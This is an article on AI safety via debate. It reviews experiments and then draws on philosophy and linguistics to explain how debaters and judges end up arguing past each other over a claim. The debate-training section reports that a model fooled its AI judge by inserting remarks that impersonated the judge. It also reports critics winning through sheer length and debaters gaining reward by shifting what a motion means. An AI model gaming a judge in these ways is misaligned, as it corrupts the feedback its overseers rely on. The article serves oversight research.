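# Claim conflation and misidentified disagreement in AI safety debate

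## How debate is meant to help a weak judge, and what must hold for it to work

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than whoever has to check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a training method. The verdict becomes the reward, and over many debates the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Researchers also run debates between models without training them further, to see whether reading a debate helps judges make better decisions.

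Debate is meant to address a problem with how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they rated highly. This depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters can't do this, the model learns to sound truthful, which isn't the same as being truthful. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares the situation to paying an expert according to how good the work looks to a non-expert. On small jobs, work that looks good usually is good. But on a long research plan or a large change to a codebase, the non-expert runs out of time and attention, and the expert is increasingly paid for being persuasive. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment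 safety case sketch based on debate*, expect the problem to get worse once AI systems match or surpass people at most tasks, because people may then be unable to assess even a system's justification for its answer. The field calls this the problem of scalable oversight.

### The game

In the 2018 proposal a debate runs as follows.

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
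4. The judge reads everything and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so neither can profit by helping the other.

Once training is over, nobody needs to hold the debate. The system can stop after step 2 and simply give its answer.

"AI safety via debate" lets each debater choose its answer, and both may choose the same one. In most later experiments, the experimenters assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that they know who should win. Some also have the debaters write each round simultaneously, because a judge may favour whoever speaks second.

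The proposal illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debaters have followed one line of objection to a point the judge can settle, without comparing every possible destination. Since each had an incentive to pick the strongest objection, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the others. Alice can't switch to Hawaii partway through, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and a debater who changes the claim loses.

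Debate depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent against an opponent who knows just as much and chooses which points to challenge. Suppose the judge can't see a photograph of a cat, and Bob claims it shows a dog. Alice points to the cat's green eye, and Bob says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then be more green just above or below it, and there isn't. Bob needs a new lie to support each earlier one, and Alice can refute his story by finding a single place where it fails. If debates generally work this way, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Whether they do is an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge, and the answer may vary by subject. The honest debater may also be unable to persuade a judge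 who already believes the false answer.

### What the comparison with PSPACE says

The proposal also offers a theoretical reason for hope, borrowed from the part of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a quick and perfectly reliable program, H. On its own, H can answer the questions that it can compute for itself. If someone hands it a candidate solution to check, it can deal with a larger class, called NP: problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. Now let Alice make a move x and Bob a reply y before H decides on the question q. Alice has a winning move exactly when

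∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which reads: there is some x such that, whatever y Bob replies with, H sides with Alice. Each further exchange adds a layer to the formula and lets the same simple judge settle harder questions. If the number of exchanges may grow with the size of the question (though no faster than a fixed power of it), the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. All of this assumes that both debaters play perfectly.

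Counting primes shows how debate can help a weak judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are a certain number of primes below a million. She also gives a count for the lower half of the range, which determines her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again points to the false part, and after about twenty rounds they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge needs only some additions and subtractions and one test, instead of checking a million numbers, and Alice can win only if her original total was true.

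Irving and his co-authors call this only an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and people are not reliable programs. The analogy also assumes that the debaters and the judge understand each claim the same way, and that the parts of a claim add up to the whole. Arithmetic meets both conditions. "The number of primes between 500,000 and 750,000" means the same thing to Alice, Bob and the judge, and the counts for the two halves of a range add up to exactly the total. Few claims in ordinary language meet these conditions.

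The proposal's one measured experiment suggests how much the honest side loses when its opponent can change its claim. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge could not see, and took turns revealing single pixels of it. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a handful of pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In six-pixel debates where the liar had to name a false digit at the outset, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. Honest wins fell to 74.4% when the liar could win on any wrong guess by the judge, which amounts to letting the liar choose a digit after the last pixel. With four pixels, they fell further, from 85.2% to 59.7%. Much of the honest side's advantage therefore came from holding its opponent to one claim, even though the game has no words and nothing in it is ambiguous.

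### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge who does well after a debate might have done just as well after hearing from a single expert. To measure what the opponent contributes, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which one adviser, whom the judge can question, argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Their debaters were people, mostly from a university debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the experts could read, though they could show the judges short quotations. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference in accuracy disappeared.

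In consultancy, an adviser who is wrong half the time is a deliberately pessimistic stand-in for a model trained on human feedback. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. A fairer version, open consultancy, lets the adviser argue for whichever answer it prefers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone who asks a chatbot a question and then has to decide whether to believe the reply is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

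### Where debate stands in 2026

Experiments that use finished models without further training have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on all nine sets of questions they tested. Debate clearly beat a judge answering alone, which is a harder test, only where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) showed the judge the whole problem, so the debaters had no extra information. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. Debate improved on open consultancy in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

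People may make better judges than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges of unfamiliar scientific topics went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no gain. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although a fall of that size could be chance.

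The 2018 proposal was for debate as a training method, and the best evidence on that use dates from August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who attacks the solution. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The baseline was ordinary training on AI feedback, with the same judge but no Bob.

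Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept climbing while her accuracy fell, and she began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grader's mistakes. With Bob, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without him, which closes about 45% of the gap to a model trained directly on the correct answers. This gain is modest. Her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because outside mathematics developers usually have no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

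In early runs, Bob won almost every exchange by writing at great length, so the Google DeepMind experimenters had to limit his critiques to 150 words. They think debate training teaches players to hack the judge by default unless something restrains them. Researchers also disagree about where the benefit comes from. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many answers and many critiques and keeping the ones that won. Adding a critic generally made the answers more accurate, but selecting for stronger critiques added almost nothing. The Google DeepMind team, however, found that critics who did not learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic at all. The two findings may be compatible, since picking the best of ten or twenty samples puts far less pressure on a judge than a full training run. Arcadia Alignment allows that a trained critic might start to matter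 when the pressure rises.

Christiano doubts that any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

### The same claim

Buhl and colleagues list further conditions that must hold before a developer can base a safety argument on debate. The human judgements on which the process relies must reward correct answers reliably enough. Debaters must not be able to win with an obfuscated argument, a false one so large that neither side can locate the flaw. Models must not hold back strategies during training that would have earned reward. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) challenges the assumption that weak judges can reliably settle complex adversarial disputes.

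All of this assumes that the two debaters and the judge are addressing the same claim. The verdict applies to the claim as the judge understood it. If the debaters were arguing about a different claim, or about different claims from each other, they are still rewarded based on the verdict, and they learn the wrong lesson.

This happens even in the mathematics experiment, where one of Bob's two main tactics was to dispute the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. He seldom won a majority that way, but he sometimes won a few votes, and so a fraction of the reward, by arguing about what the question meant. Carro and colleagues foresaw the opposite problem. Models that have learned to be truthful, when told to defend a falsehood, might interpret it so loosely that both sides end up saying the same thing in different words. To prevent this, Carro and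 colleagues required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning consistent with a broader stance on the topic.

**Claim conflation** is treating two claims as one when one could be true and the other false. For example, a drug can lower blood pressure without prolonging anyone's life. If a debater wins a debate about whether the drug prolongs life by proving that it lowers blood pressure, they have won by conflation, whether or not they meant to.

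**Misidentified disagreement** is the mistake of thinking a dispute depends on a claim when it does not. For example, two doctors may argue over whether a drug trial was well run, even though both would trust its result enough to prescribe the drug if the side effects were milder. They disagree only about whether the side effects are worth bearing. A judge who rules on the quality of the trial answers a real question but does not resolve their disagreement.

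Suppose Alice and Bob debate the motion "AI will be bad for workers". Alice, who is for the motion, argues that jobs will get worse, with closer monitoring, lower pay and less say over how the work is done. Bob, who is against it, argues that the number of jobs will not fall. Both argue competently and neither lies. After reading the whole debate, the judge must name a winner.

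## Telling one disagreement from two

Nothing Alice said contradicts anything Bob said, because jobs can get worse while their number holds steady. Before the judge can name a winner, someone has to find out whether the two debaters disagree, and if so, about what. Philosophers and linguists have worked on this problem in human disputes, and a judge of AI debates can borrow most of their methods.

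### Barring the word

William James told the best-known story about a verbal dispute. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk always stays between them. The people arguing agree on every movement the man and the squirrel make, but disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing from the north of the squirrel to its east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

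Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on the people as well as the sentence. The same sentence could start a factual dispute if the parties disagreed about, say, whether an animal it mentions was a squirrel or a mouse. Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal even when one party is simply wrong about what the word means in English, because settling the word's meaning would end the dispute.

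People often can't define words they use perfectly well, so asking them to define their terms may not show whether they really disagree. Chalmers proposes a method that needs no definitions. The parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about as part of the original dispute. If they find one, they have a real disagreement and can argue about that instead. If they can't, the original dispute was probably only verbal. For example, people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet have little left to dispute about Pluto itself once they give up the word "planet", but people arguing about whether someone is a murderer usually still disagree about what the person did after they give up "murderer". If the new sentence contains another suspect word, the parties give that up too and repeat the process.

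The method requires a way to tell whether one disagreement is part of another, and Chalmers suggests a test. The disagreement over the new sentence is part of the original one if the parties, being reasonable, would agree that the original sentence is true once they agreed that the new one is true, and would agree that the original is false once they agreed that the new one is false. The test can also show that a disagreement has been misidentified. If the two doctors came to agree that the drug trial was well run, they would still differ over whether to prescribe the drug, so a disagreement about the trial's quality is not part of that dispute.

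Taken literally, the test is too strict for many debates. A motion may rest on several contested claims, and settling one may leave the parties disagreeing about the others. A judge should therefore hold the other claims fixed when testing each one.

If Alice and Bob can't use the phrase "bad for workers", Alice is left with her claim about the quality of jobs, and Bob with his about their number. The judge then asks each of them whether they accept the other's claim. If both do, they disagree only about whether to call such a future "bad for workers". If Bob replies that jobs will get better, he and Alice disagree about job quality, and he has not yet argued for his view. Chalmers calls a dispute partly verbal when the parties understand a sentence differently and also disagree about something it could mean.

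When two sides define a term differently, Chalmers numbers the definitions. For example, one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. These become freedom-1 and freedom-2. The philosophers may still disagree about which one moral responsibility requires, which gives them something to debate. But if they agree about everything that freedom-1 and freedom-2 involve, they were only arguing about which one to call "freedom".

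Chalmers offers this as a rule of thumb, and it has an exception. If a language's only moral word were "good", people forbidden to use it could not state even a real moral disagreement. He thinks this rarely happens in English. A judge who has forbidden "bad" should still check whether the debaters would recommend different actions.

### Debaters who don't mean it, and agreement that isn't there

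*Merely Verbal Disputes* (Jenkins, 2013) defines a merely verbal dispute as one in which the parties are sincere and do not disagree about the subject matter, but seem to because they use some piece of language differently. Knoll gives the example of two speakers who use "billion" differently, and finds that philosophers widely agree on two conditions for such disputes.

The sincerity requirement is awkward here because debaters usually argue for an assigned answer. Asking what they really believe makes little sense, but the judge can ask what each debater accepts for the purposes of the debate. Linguists use "common ground" for the propositions that participants in a conversation behave as if they all hold to be true, whatever they privately think. If Bob does not dispute Alice's claim about job quality when the judge asks him about it, the claim enters the common ground and the judge can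 stop treating it as disputed.

People can accept a sentence without accepting what the other side meant by it. Naess (2005), in *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement*, imagines a speaker who expresses a proposition in a sentence and a hearer who answers "yes" or "certainly" but may have understood a different proposition. Naess, a Norwegian philosopher who used questionnaires to study how people understand words, called this pseudo-agreement. The opposite mistake is pseudo-disagreement, in which people with compatible views seem to disagree. In *Can there be, ultimately, only one valid total system* (2005), he considers whether all philosophical controversy might be pseudo-disagreement, caused by philosophers' failure to translate between their different styles of expression. His remedy was to replace a sentence with one that allows fewer interpretations, though he did not expect to eliminate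 all ambiguity.

Pseudo-agreement may do more damage, because nobody has a reason to look for it. Suppose Alice and Bob agree in a debate that "pay will rise". Alice means average pay, which a few very high salaries can pull up, and Bob means the pay of a typical worker. The judge treats the point as settled and builds on it. A judge who forbids suspect words only where the debaters disagree will miss the difference, so it is worth also forbidding them in any concession that the argument relies on heavily.

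### Which question is each side answering?

A judge who can't interrupt the debaters has to work from the transcript. *Information structure in discourse*, by the linguist Craige Roberts (2012), offers a way to do so. Roberts treats conversation as a cooperative game in which people try to find out how things are. Once they take up a question, they are committed to it until they answer it or discover that they can't. They often break it into smaller questions. To find out who ate what, they may ask what Hilary ate, and to answer that, they may ask whether Hilary ate bagels. The question they are working on at any moment is the **question under discussion**. Nobody needs to have asked it aloud, and listeners often have to infer it from what people say.

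An assertion is relevant, in Roberts's sense, if it gives at least a partial answer to that question. A partial answer settles at least one of the possibilities the question raises. "Who did Mary invite?" raises one possibility for each person she might have invited, so "She didn't invite Grace" is a partial answer. A yes-or-no question raises only one possibility, so an assertion must settle that one to be relevant.

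Under this definition, Alice and Bob are each answering a question that the other isn't addressing. Suppose the motion means that AI will make jobs fewer or worse. If Alice is right about job quality, the answer is yes, whatever happens to the number of jobs. Bob's claim that the number will not fall doesn't settle the question, since jobs could still get worse. Suppose instead that the motion means AI will make jobs both fewer and worse. If Bob is right, the answer is no, and Alice's claim doesn't settle the question.

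Debaters rarely prove anything outright, so a judge should ask what an argument would settle if it succeeded completely. The judge should also be slow to dismiss an argument as irrelevant. In one of Roberts's examples, someone asks what seafood John will eat, and someone else replies, "Isn't he allergic to clams?" The reply is relevant because both speakers assume that people won't eat what they are allergic to. Bob may also be relying on an unstated assumption, perhaps that employers can't make jobs worse while they still need as many workers, because people would leave. In that case, his figures on the number of jobs are evidence about their quality, and he hasn't confused the two. But Alice should then have the chance to attack the assumption as a claim in its own right.

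### When the word is worth arguing about

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that a dispute over a word isn't always a waste of time, because people who mean different things by the word may still have a genuine disagreement. Suppose two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't. They both know exactly how hot it is, but they may set the threshold for "spicy" differently, so that each says something true. Cooks tend to stop adding spice to a chili they call spicy, so where they set the threshold affects how they cook. Oscar thinks they should use the word so that it applies to this chili, and Callie thinks they shouldn't, so they disagree even if what each said about the chili is true.

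Plunkett and Sundell call this a **metalinguistic negotiation**, a dispute, usually unspoken, about how people should use a word. The United Nations defines torture in terms of severe physical or mental suffering inflicted for purposes such as obtaining information. The US Justice Department once reserved the word for far more extreme pain, like that of organ failure, the lasting loss of a major bodily function or death. Two people who argue about whether waterboarding is torture may each be right by their own definition, but it still matters a great deal which definition governs the treatment of prisoners.

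Chalmers would accept much of this. He lists torture, laws and contracts among the cases where words have serious consequences, and he keeps the phrase "merely verbal" for disputes where they don't. The two accounts differ mostly on what the parties are discussing. For Plunkett and Sundell, the cooks' immediate topic is the word, even if they argue about it only because they have to decide how to season the chili. Chalmers would have them talk about the seasoning. His advice is more useful to a judge, since people can answer "Should we add more chili powder?" without first agreeing on what counts as spicy. Agreeing on a word also doesn't always end an argument about values. Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values.

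A judge who suspects a metalinguistic negotiation should find out what depends on the label. If nothing depends on it, the judge can drop the label. Otherwise, the choice of definition is a separate question, which calls for reasons about what the definition is for. The judge should still decide the facts under each definition.

However, the debaters should not get to settle the meaning by winning. Oscar and Callie can settle it between themselves because they are making their own chili, but debaters are answering somebody else's question. A ministry that asks whether AI will be bad for workers because it has to budget for unemployment benefits needs to know about the number of jobs. A labour inspectorate planning its work for the next decade needs to know about the quality of jobs. When Bob disputed the meaning of "numbers" in the Google DeepMind mathematics experiment, the problem already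 had an answer key, which no argument about usage could change. If the purpose of a question doesn't fix its meaning, the judge should ask whoever posed it, or give a separate verdict for each meaning.

### Four disputes about a night bus

Two town councillors, Vera and Tom, are arguing about a night bus. Their argument could go wrong in several ways, and a judge would need to respond to each one differently.

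Two people can use the same word to make different claims. Suppose one councillor, Vera, says the bus is cheap and another, Tom, says it isn't. Vera means the cost per mile, while Tom means the cost per passenger. If they stop using "cheap", they have two figures to check. A judge can rule on both figures but has no reason to prefer either councillor's use of "cheap".

*Different claims that are both true.* Vera says the bus has reduced drink-driving. "No," says Tom, "it loses money." Tom's "no" sounds like a denial of Vera's claim, but he has changed the subject. This time the confusion doesn't come from an ambiguous word. The judge should accept both statements and ask which of them bears on the council's decision.

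*They agree on the claim but dispute its importance.* Both accept that the bus prevents five crashes a year and loses £200,000. Vera thinks this is money well spent and Tom doesn't. Better crash statistics would not settle their dispute. A judge who declares a winner is expressing a preference about how to spend public money, and should say so in the verdict.

Two people can have a real dispute about a premise that doesn't explain why they reach different conclusions. Vera and Tom, two councillors, spend an evening arguing over whether the driver counted the bus passengers correctly. Yet even on Tom's lower count, both would keep the bus if the town could recruit enough drivers. Vera thinks it can, and Tom thinks it can't. A judge could settle their dispute about the count, but the answer wouldn't change either councillor's vote. They disagree about keeping the bus because they disagree about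 recruitment, which people in this field would call the crux.

A judge can tell these situations apart by asking the following questions in order.

1. What does the person who posed the question intend to do with the answer? If this fixes the meaning of the motion, use that meaning.
2. What does each debater claim, without using the contested word?
3. Which of these claims does the other side reject?
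4. If the debaters agreed on a rejected claim, would either of them change sides on the motion? If not, look for a claim that would make one of them do so.
5. If they reject none of each other's claims, are they arguing about a word or about what matters more?

The last question may leave the judge without a winner, which is awkward in training because the developer has to turn the verdict into a reward. The developer could split the reward equally between the two sides or discard the debate. Either would be better than rewarding one side for winning a disagreement that did not exist.

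### What the reading is worth

Let N be the claim that total employment will fall, and Q the claim that average job quality will fall. Suppose the judge reads the debate and then gives N a probability of 0.3 and Q a probability of 0.7.

"N or Q" is true whenever Q is, so its probability is at least 0.7. It reaches 1 if N and Q never occur together. "N and Q" requires N, so its probability is at most 0.3, and it could be 0. The rule that connects them is

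P(N or Q) = P(N) + P(Q) − P(N and Q).

Here P(N) and P(Q) add up to 1, so the probability of "N or Q" is 1 minus the probability of "N and Q". The same evidence therefore makes the judge as confident in answering yes on one reading as in answering no on the other.

Suppose Alice argues for the motion, Bob argues against it, and each debater's reward is the probability that the judge gives to their side. This is similar to the mathematics experiment, which divided the reward according to the judge's votes.

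| What "bad for workers" means | Alice's reward | Bob's reward | Winner if the likelier side takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs (N) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Bob |
| Worse jobs (Q) | 0.7 | 0.3 | Alice |
| Fewer or worse jobs (N or Q) | 0.7 to 1 | 0 to 0.3 | Alice |
| Fewer and worse jobs (N and Q) | 0 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 1 | Bob |

The most likely outcome is that jobs will get worse but their number won't fall. Its probability is between 0.4 and 0.7, and no other combination can exceed 0.3. If it happens, both debaters will have been right in everything they argued, but one of them will still lose.

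Alice can gain more by changing what the judge takes the motion to mean than by proving half of it. Suppose N and Q are independent, so that "N or Q" has a probability of 0.79 and "N and Q" has 0.21. If the judge starts with the "and" reading and Alice shifts it to "or", her reward rises by 0.58. If the reading stays at "and" and she proves beyond doubt that employment will fall, her reward rises from 0.21 to 0.7, a gain of 0.49. Debaters can learn to equivocate deliberately, but the reward is just as misleading if the judge settles on a reading by accident. If half of judges read "or" and half read "and", Alice's average reward is exactly 0.5, whether or not N and Q tend to occur together.

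A judge who reported 0.3 for N and 0.7 for Q would avoid most of this. But "bad for workers" could also mean bad on balance, and the two numbers aren't enough to settle that claim. Somebody would have to say how many extra jobs make up for a given decline in quality. On that reading, Alice and Bob would be in the same position as the councillors who agree about the crashes and the money.

### Jobs and job quality do come apart

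Labour market evidence suggests that employment and job quality don't always rise and fall together, which makes the example more important. It also suggests that even "fewer jobs" covers several different claims.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment was 19% below that of their peers. Alice could cite this gap and Bob could cite the lack of widespread displacement, and neither would be misrepresenting the study. "AI is reducing employment" may be true of young people in certain occupations but false of the workforce as a whole. After replacing "bad for workers" with "fewer jobs", the judge still has to ask which workers the claim is about.

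Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, reports a similar split in France, where permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. An employer can hire fewer people and stay the same size if fewer leave, so a fall in hiring does not show that N is true. A permanent contract is also part of what makes a job good, so if young people are getting temporary contracts instead, the finding bears on Q as well.

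Pay and employment can even move in opposite directions. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) studied how the tasks within occupations changed over four decades. When automation took away the simpler tasks, as it did for accounting clerks, the remaining work required more expertise, so wages rose and employment fell. When it took away the expert tasks, as it did for inventory clerks, less qualified people could do the job, so wages fell and employment rose. Alice and Bob could have the same argument about whether automation had been bad for accounting clerks, but with the sides reversed, because the remaining jobs paid better but there were fewer of them.

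These results concern particular occupations and earlier waves of automation, and wages are only one part of job quality, so the judge cannot infer from them how N and Q will be related across the whole economy as AI spreads. But they are a reason not to assume that the two go together. The less N and Q overlap, the more the reward depends on how the judge reads the motion. If they could never both be true, "N or Q" would have a probability of 1 and "N and Q" a probability of 0, and the judge's reading would determine the entire reward.

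## How people misread what an argument is about

A judge has to notice that a motion has more than one reading before giving a separate verdict on each. People often don't notice, partly because they assume everyone else uses words as they do.

### Who shares your concept of a finch?

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States for *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* and gave each of them one word, either an animal such as "finch" or a politician's name. Participants answered questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" for all 36 pairs of the other nine animals (or politicians). They answered every question twice, each time guessing how many people in a hundred would agree with them.

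People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not answering at random. Marti and colleagues then sorted the people who had seen the same word into groups that answered alike, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Their statistical model starts with a preference for few groups. If n people fall into groups of sizes x₁ to xₖ, the starting probability of that grouping is

(x₁ − 1)! × … × (xₖ − 1)! / n!

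With four people, one group of four has a probability of 1/4, while four groups of one have a probability of 1/24. The answers have to differ enough to outweigh this bias toward fewer groups. The model also lets members of a group differ from one another about as often as people differed from their own earlier answers. It still found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

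The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. A debate needs two debaters and a judge to share a concept, which is less likely. Suppose half of people have one concept of a word, 30% a second and 20% a third. Two random people share a concept with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and three do with probability 0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ = 0.16.

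The participants were mostly unaware of this variety. They typically guessed that about two-thirds of people would agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%. Even when almost nobody else gave the same answer, most thought they were in the majority.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and their answers produced similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

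The group counts probably overstate how often people misunderstand each other. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still mean the same bird. Everybody who says "Joe Biden" means the same man, so the groups for politicians may reflect different opinions of him more than different meanings of his name. *Avoiding Conflict* argues more generally that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on concepts. Differences between concepts matter more for a phrase like "bad for workers", because the features people consider important determine whether they think the phrase applies. The participants' overconfidence is harder to discount and more worrying for debate, because it makes what Naess called pseudo-agreement easy to miss.

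AI debaters may vary less than people do. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) compares ten open-source language models with human data on similarity judgements and on the colours people associate with words. The main result, according to the Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, is that alignment training makes models' concepts less diverse. This could help, because if Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, they are more likely to understand the motion in the same way. It could also hurt, because if the human judge understands the motion differently, neither debater has a reason to point this out.

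### Replies to something nobody said

A **straw man** is a distorted version of an opponent's claim that a speaker attacks in place of the real one. Experimenters write these distortions deliberately, but readers have to do the same thing when a distortion is accidental, which is to notice that the reply is about a different claim.

Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, tested this with 20 left-wing volunteers and 30 short political exchanges. In 20 of the exchanges, the second speaker changed the scope of what the first had said. For example, one speaker says we should do more to help refugees fleeing war, and the other replies that we can't let in "anyone and everyone" without background checks. The volunteers first read the exchanges under time pressure, then reread them at their own pace and rated each argument's quality out of 10, under instructions to ignore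 their own politics. Finally, they explained their ratings to an interviewer, with the exchanges still in front of them.

Replies that contained a straw man scored 0.85 points lower on average than replies that didn't. Yet in the interviews the volunteers pointed out the distortion less than half the time. The interviewer never asked about distortion directly, so some volunteers may have noticed it without saying so. Seremeta and colleagues doubt this, at least for right-wing replies, because the volunteers wanted to justify the low marks they had given those replies. A reply's politics affected its rating far more than distortion did. Left-wing replies with a straw man averaged 6.0, while right-wing replies without one averaged 3.1.

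The timed part of the experiment is harder to interpret. After each exchange that contained a straw man, the volunteers answered a yes-or-no question about what the first speaker had said, and they made more mistakes when the question used the distorted wording. Seremeta and colleagues conclude that the straw men did not distort memory. But the correct answer to a distorted question was "no", so people who had absorbed the distortion would make the same mistakes as people who tend to say yes. With only 20 participants, the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

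In *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, Schumann (2022) tested whether readers notice disagreement when a reply distorts the first speaker's argument. Two groups of French speakers (37 and 38 people) read 40 dialogues. In one, Barbara says that young parents need more support because having a child brings a lot of financial responsibility. Alexandre replies that the family allowance should go up. His reason in the fair version is that parents are under economic pressure, and in the distorted version it is that "it is only about the money". Readers rated how far Alexandre agreed with Barbara's reason on a scale from 1 to 6. Across the dialogues, fair replies averaged 4.65 and distorted ones 4.04. Asking about disagreement instead of agreement made no significant difference.

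Readers saw less agreement when Alexandre replaced Barbara's reason with a different one, but on average they still placed him on the agreeing side of 3.5, the middle of the scale. These averages support a weaker conclusion than Schumann's, which is that people easily notice the disagreement. Schumann also did not ask readers whether the two speakers disagreed about a fact, a value or the meaning of a word. A judge needs to be able to tell, and none of the straw man experiments described here measured whether people can.

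*What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) reports three experiments on when readers accept a straw man. They accepted it more readily when it distorted an opponent's supporting argument rather than the position itself, when it echoed something the opponent had said outright rather than implied, and when it left out the French word *puisque* ("since"), which signals that a reason comes from someone else. A judge should therefore check the reasons at least as carefully as the conclusions. Most judges would probably notice if Bob misstated the motion, but they might miss it if he restated Alice's evidence about pay as evidence about the number of jobs.

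### Does it change the verdict?

Noticing a distortion doesn't necessarily change readers' minds. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, ran three experiments with 200 people each. Participants read six exchanges in which two speakers recommended different charities. The second speaker either restated the first speaker's case fairly, distorted it, or didn't mention it, and in each case then gave the same argument for the other charity.

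Younis found that readers rated speakers who distorted the other side's case 0.35 to 0.39 points lower on a seven-point scale of trustworthiness and about 0.7 points lower on a scale of reasonableness. But there was no significant effect on how persuasive readers found the speakers, or on which charity readers would choose for a $1,000 donation. Younis suggests that readers judged how fairly the speakers behaved separately from how good their reasons were.

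That would be encouraging for debate, but the experiment was an easy test. The second speaker never used the distortion to refute anything, so readers could ignore it and still have a complete argument to assess. Younis had also checked beforehand that readers recognised the distortions as inaccurate, by having 81 other people rate them for accuracy. The distorted versions averaged 2.54 out of 7. The fair versions averaged only 4.88, less than a point above "undecided", so these readers weren't very sure that even a faithful summary was accurate.

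Other experiments have found effects in both directions. Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009), whose work Younis summarises, asked people to choose between two invented candidates for public office, one of whom sometimes used a straw man. The straw man made no difference overall or when participants thought the election was in their own state, but it helped the candidate when they thought it was in a distant one. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. By contrast, in the three experiments of *Argument Stretching*, slightly invalid arguments reduced support for both the politicians who used them and their policies. Whether substituting a claim helps the speaker seems to depend on how attentive the audience is and how obvious the substitution is.

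### Answering the other side's words

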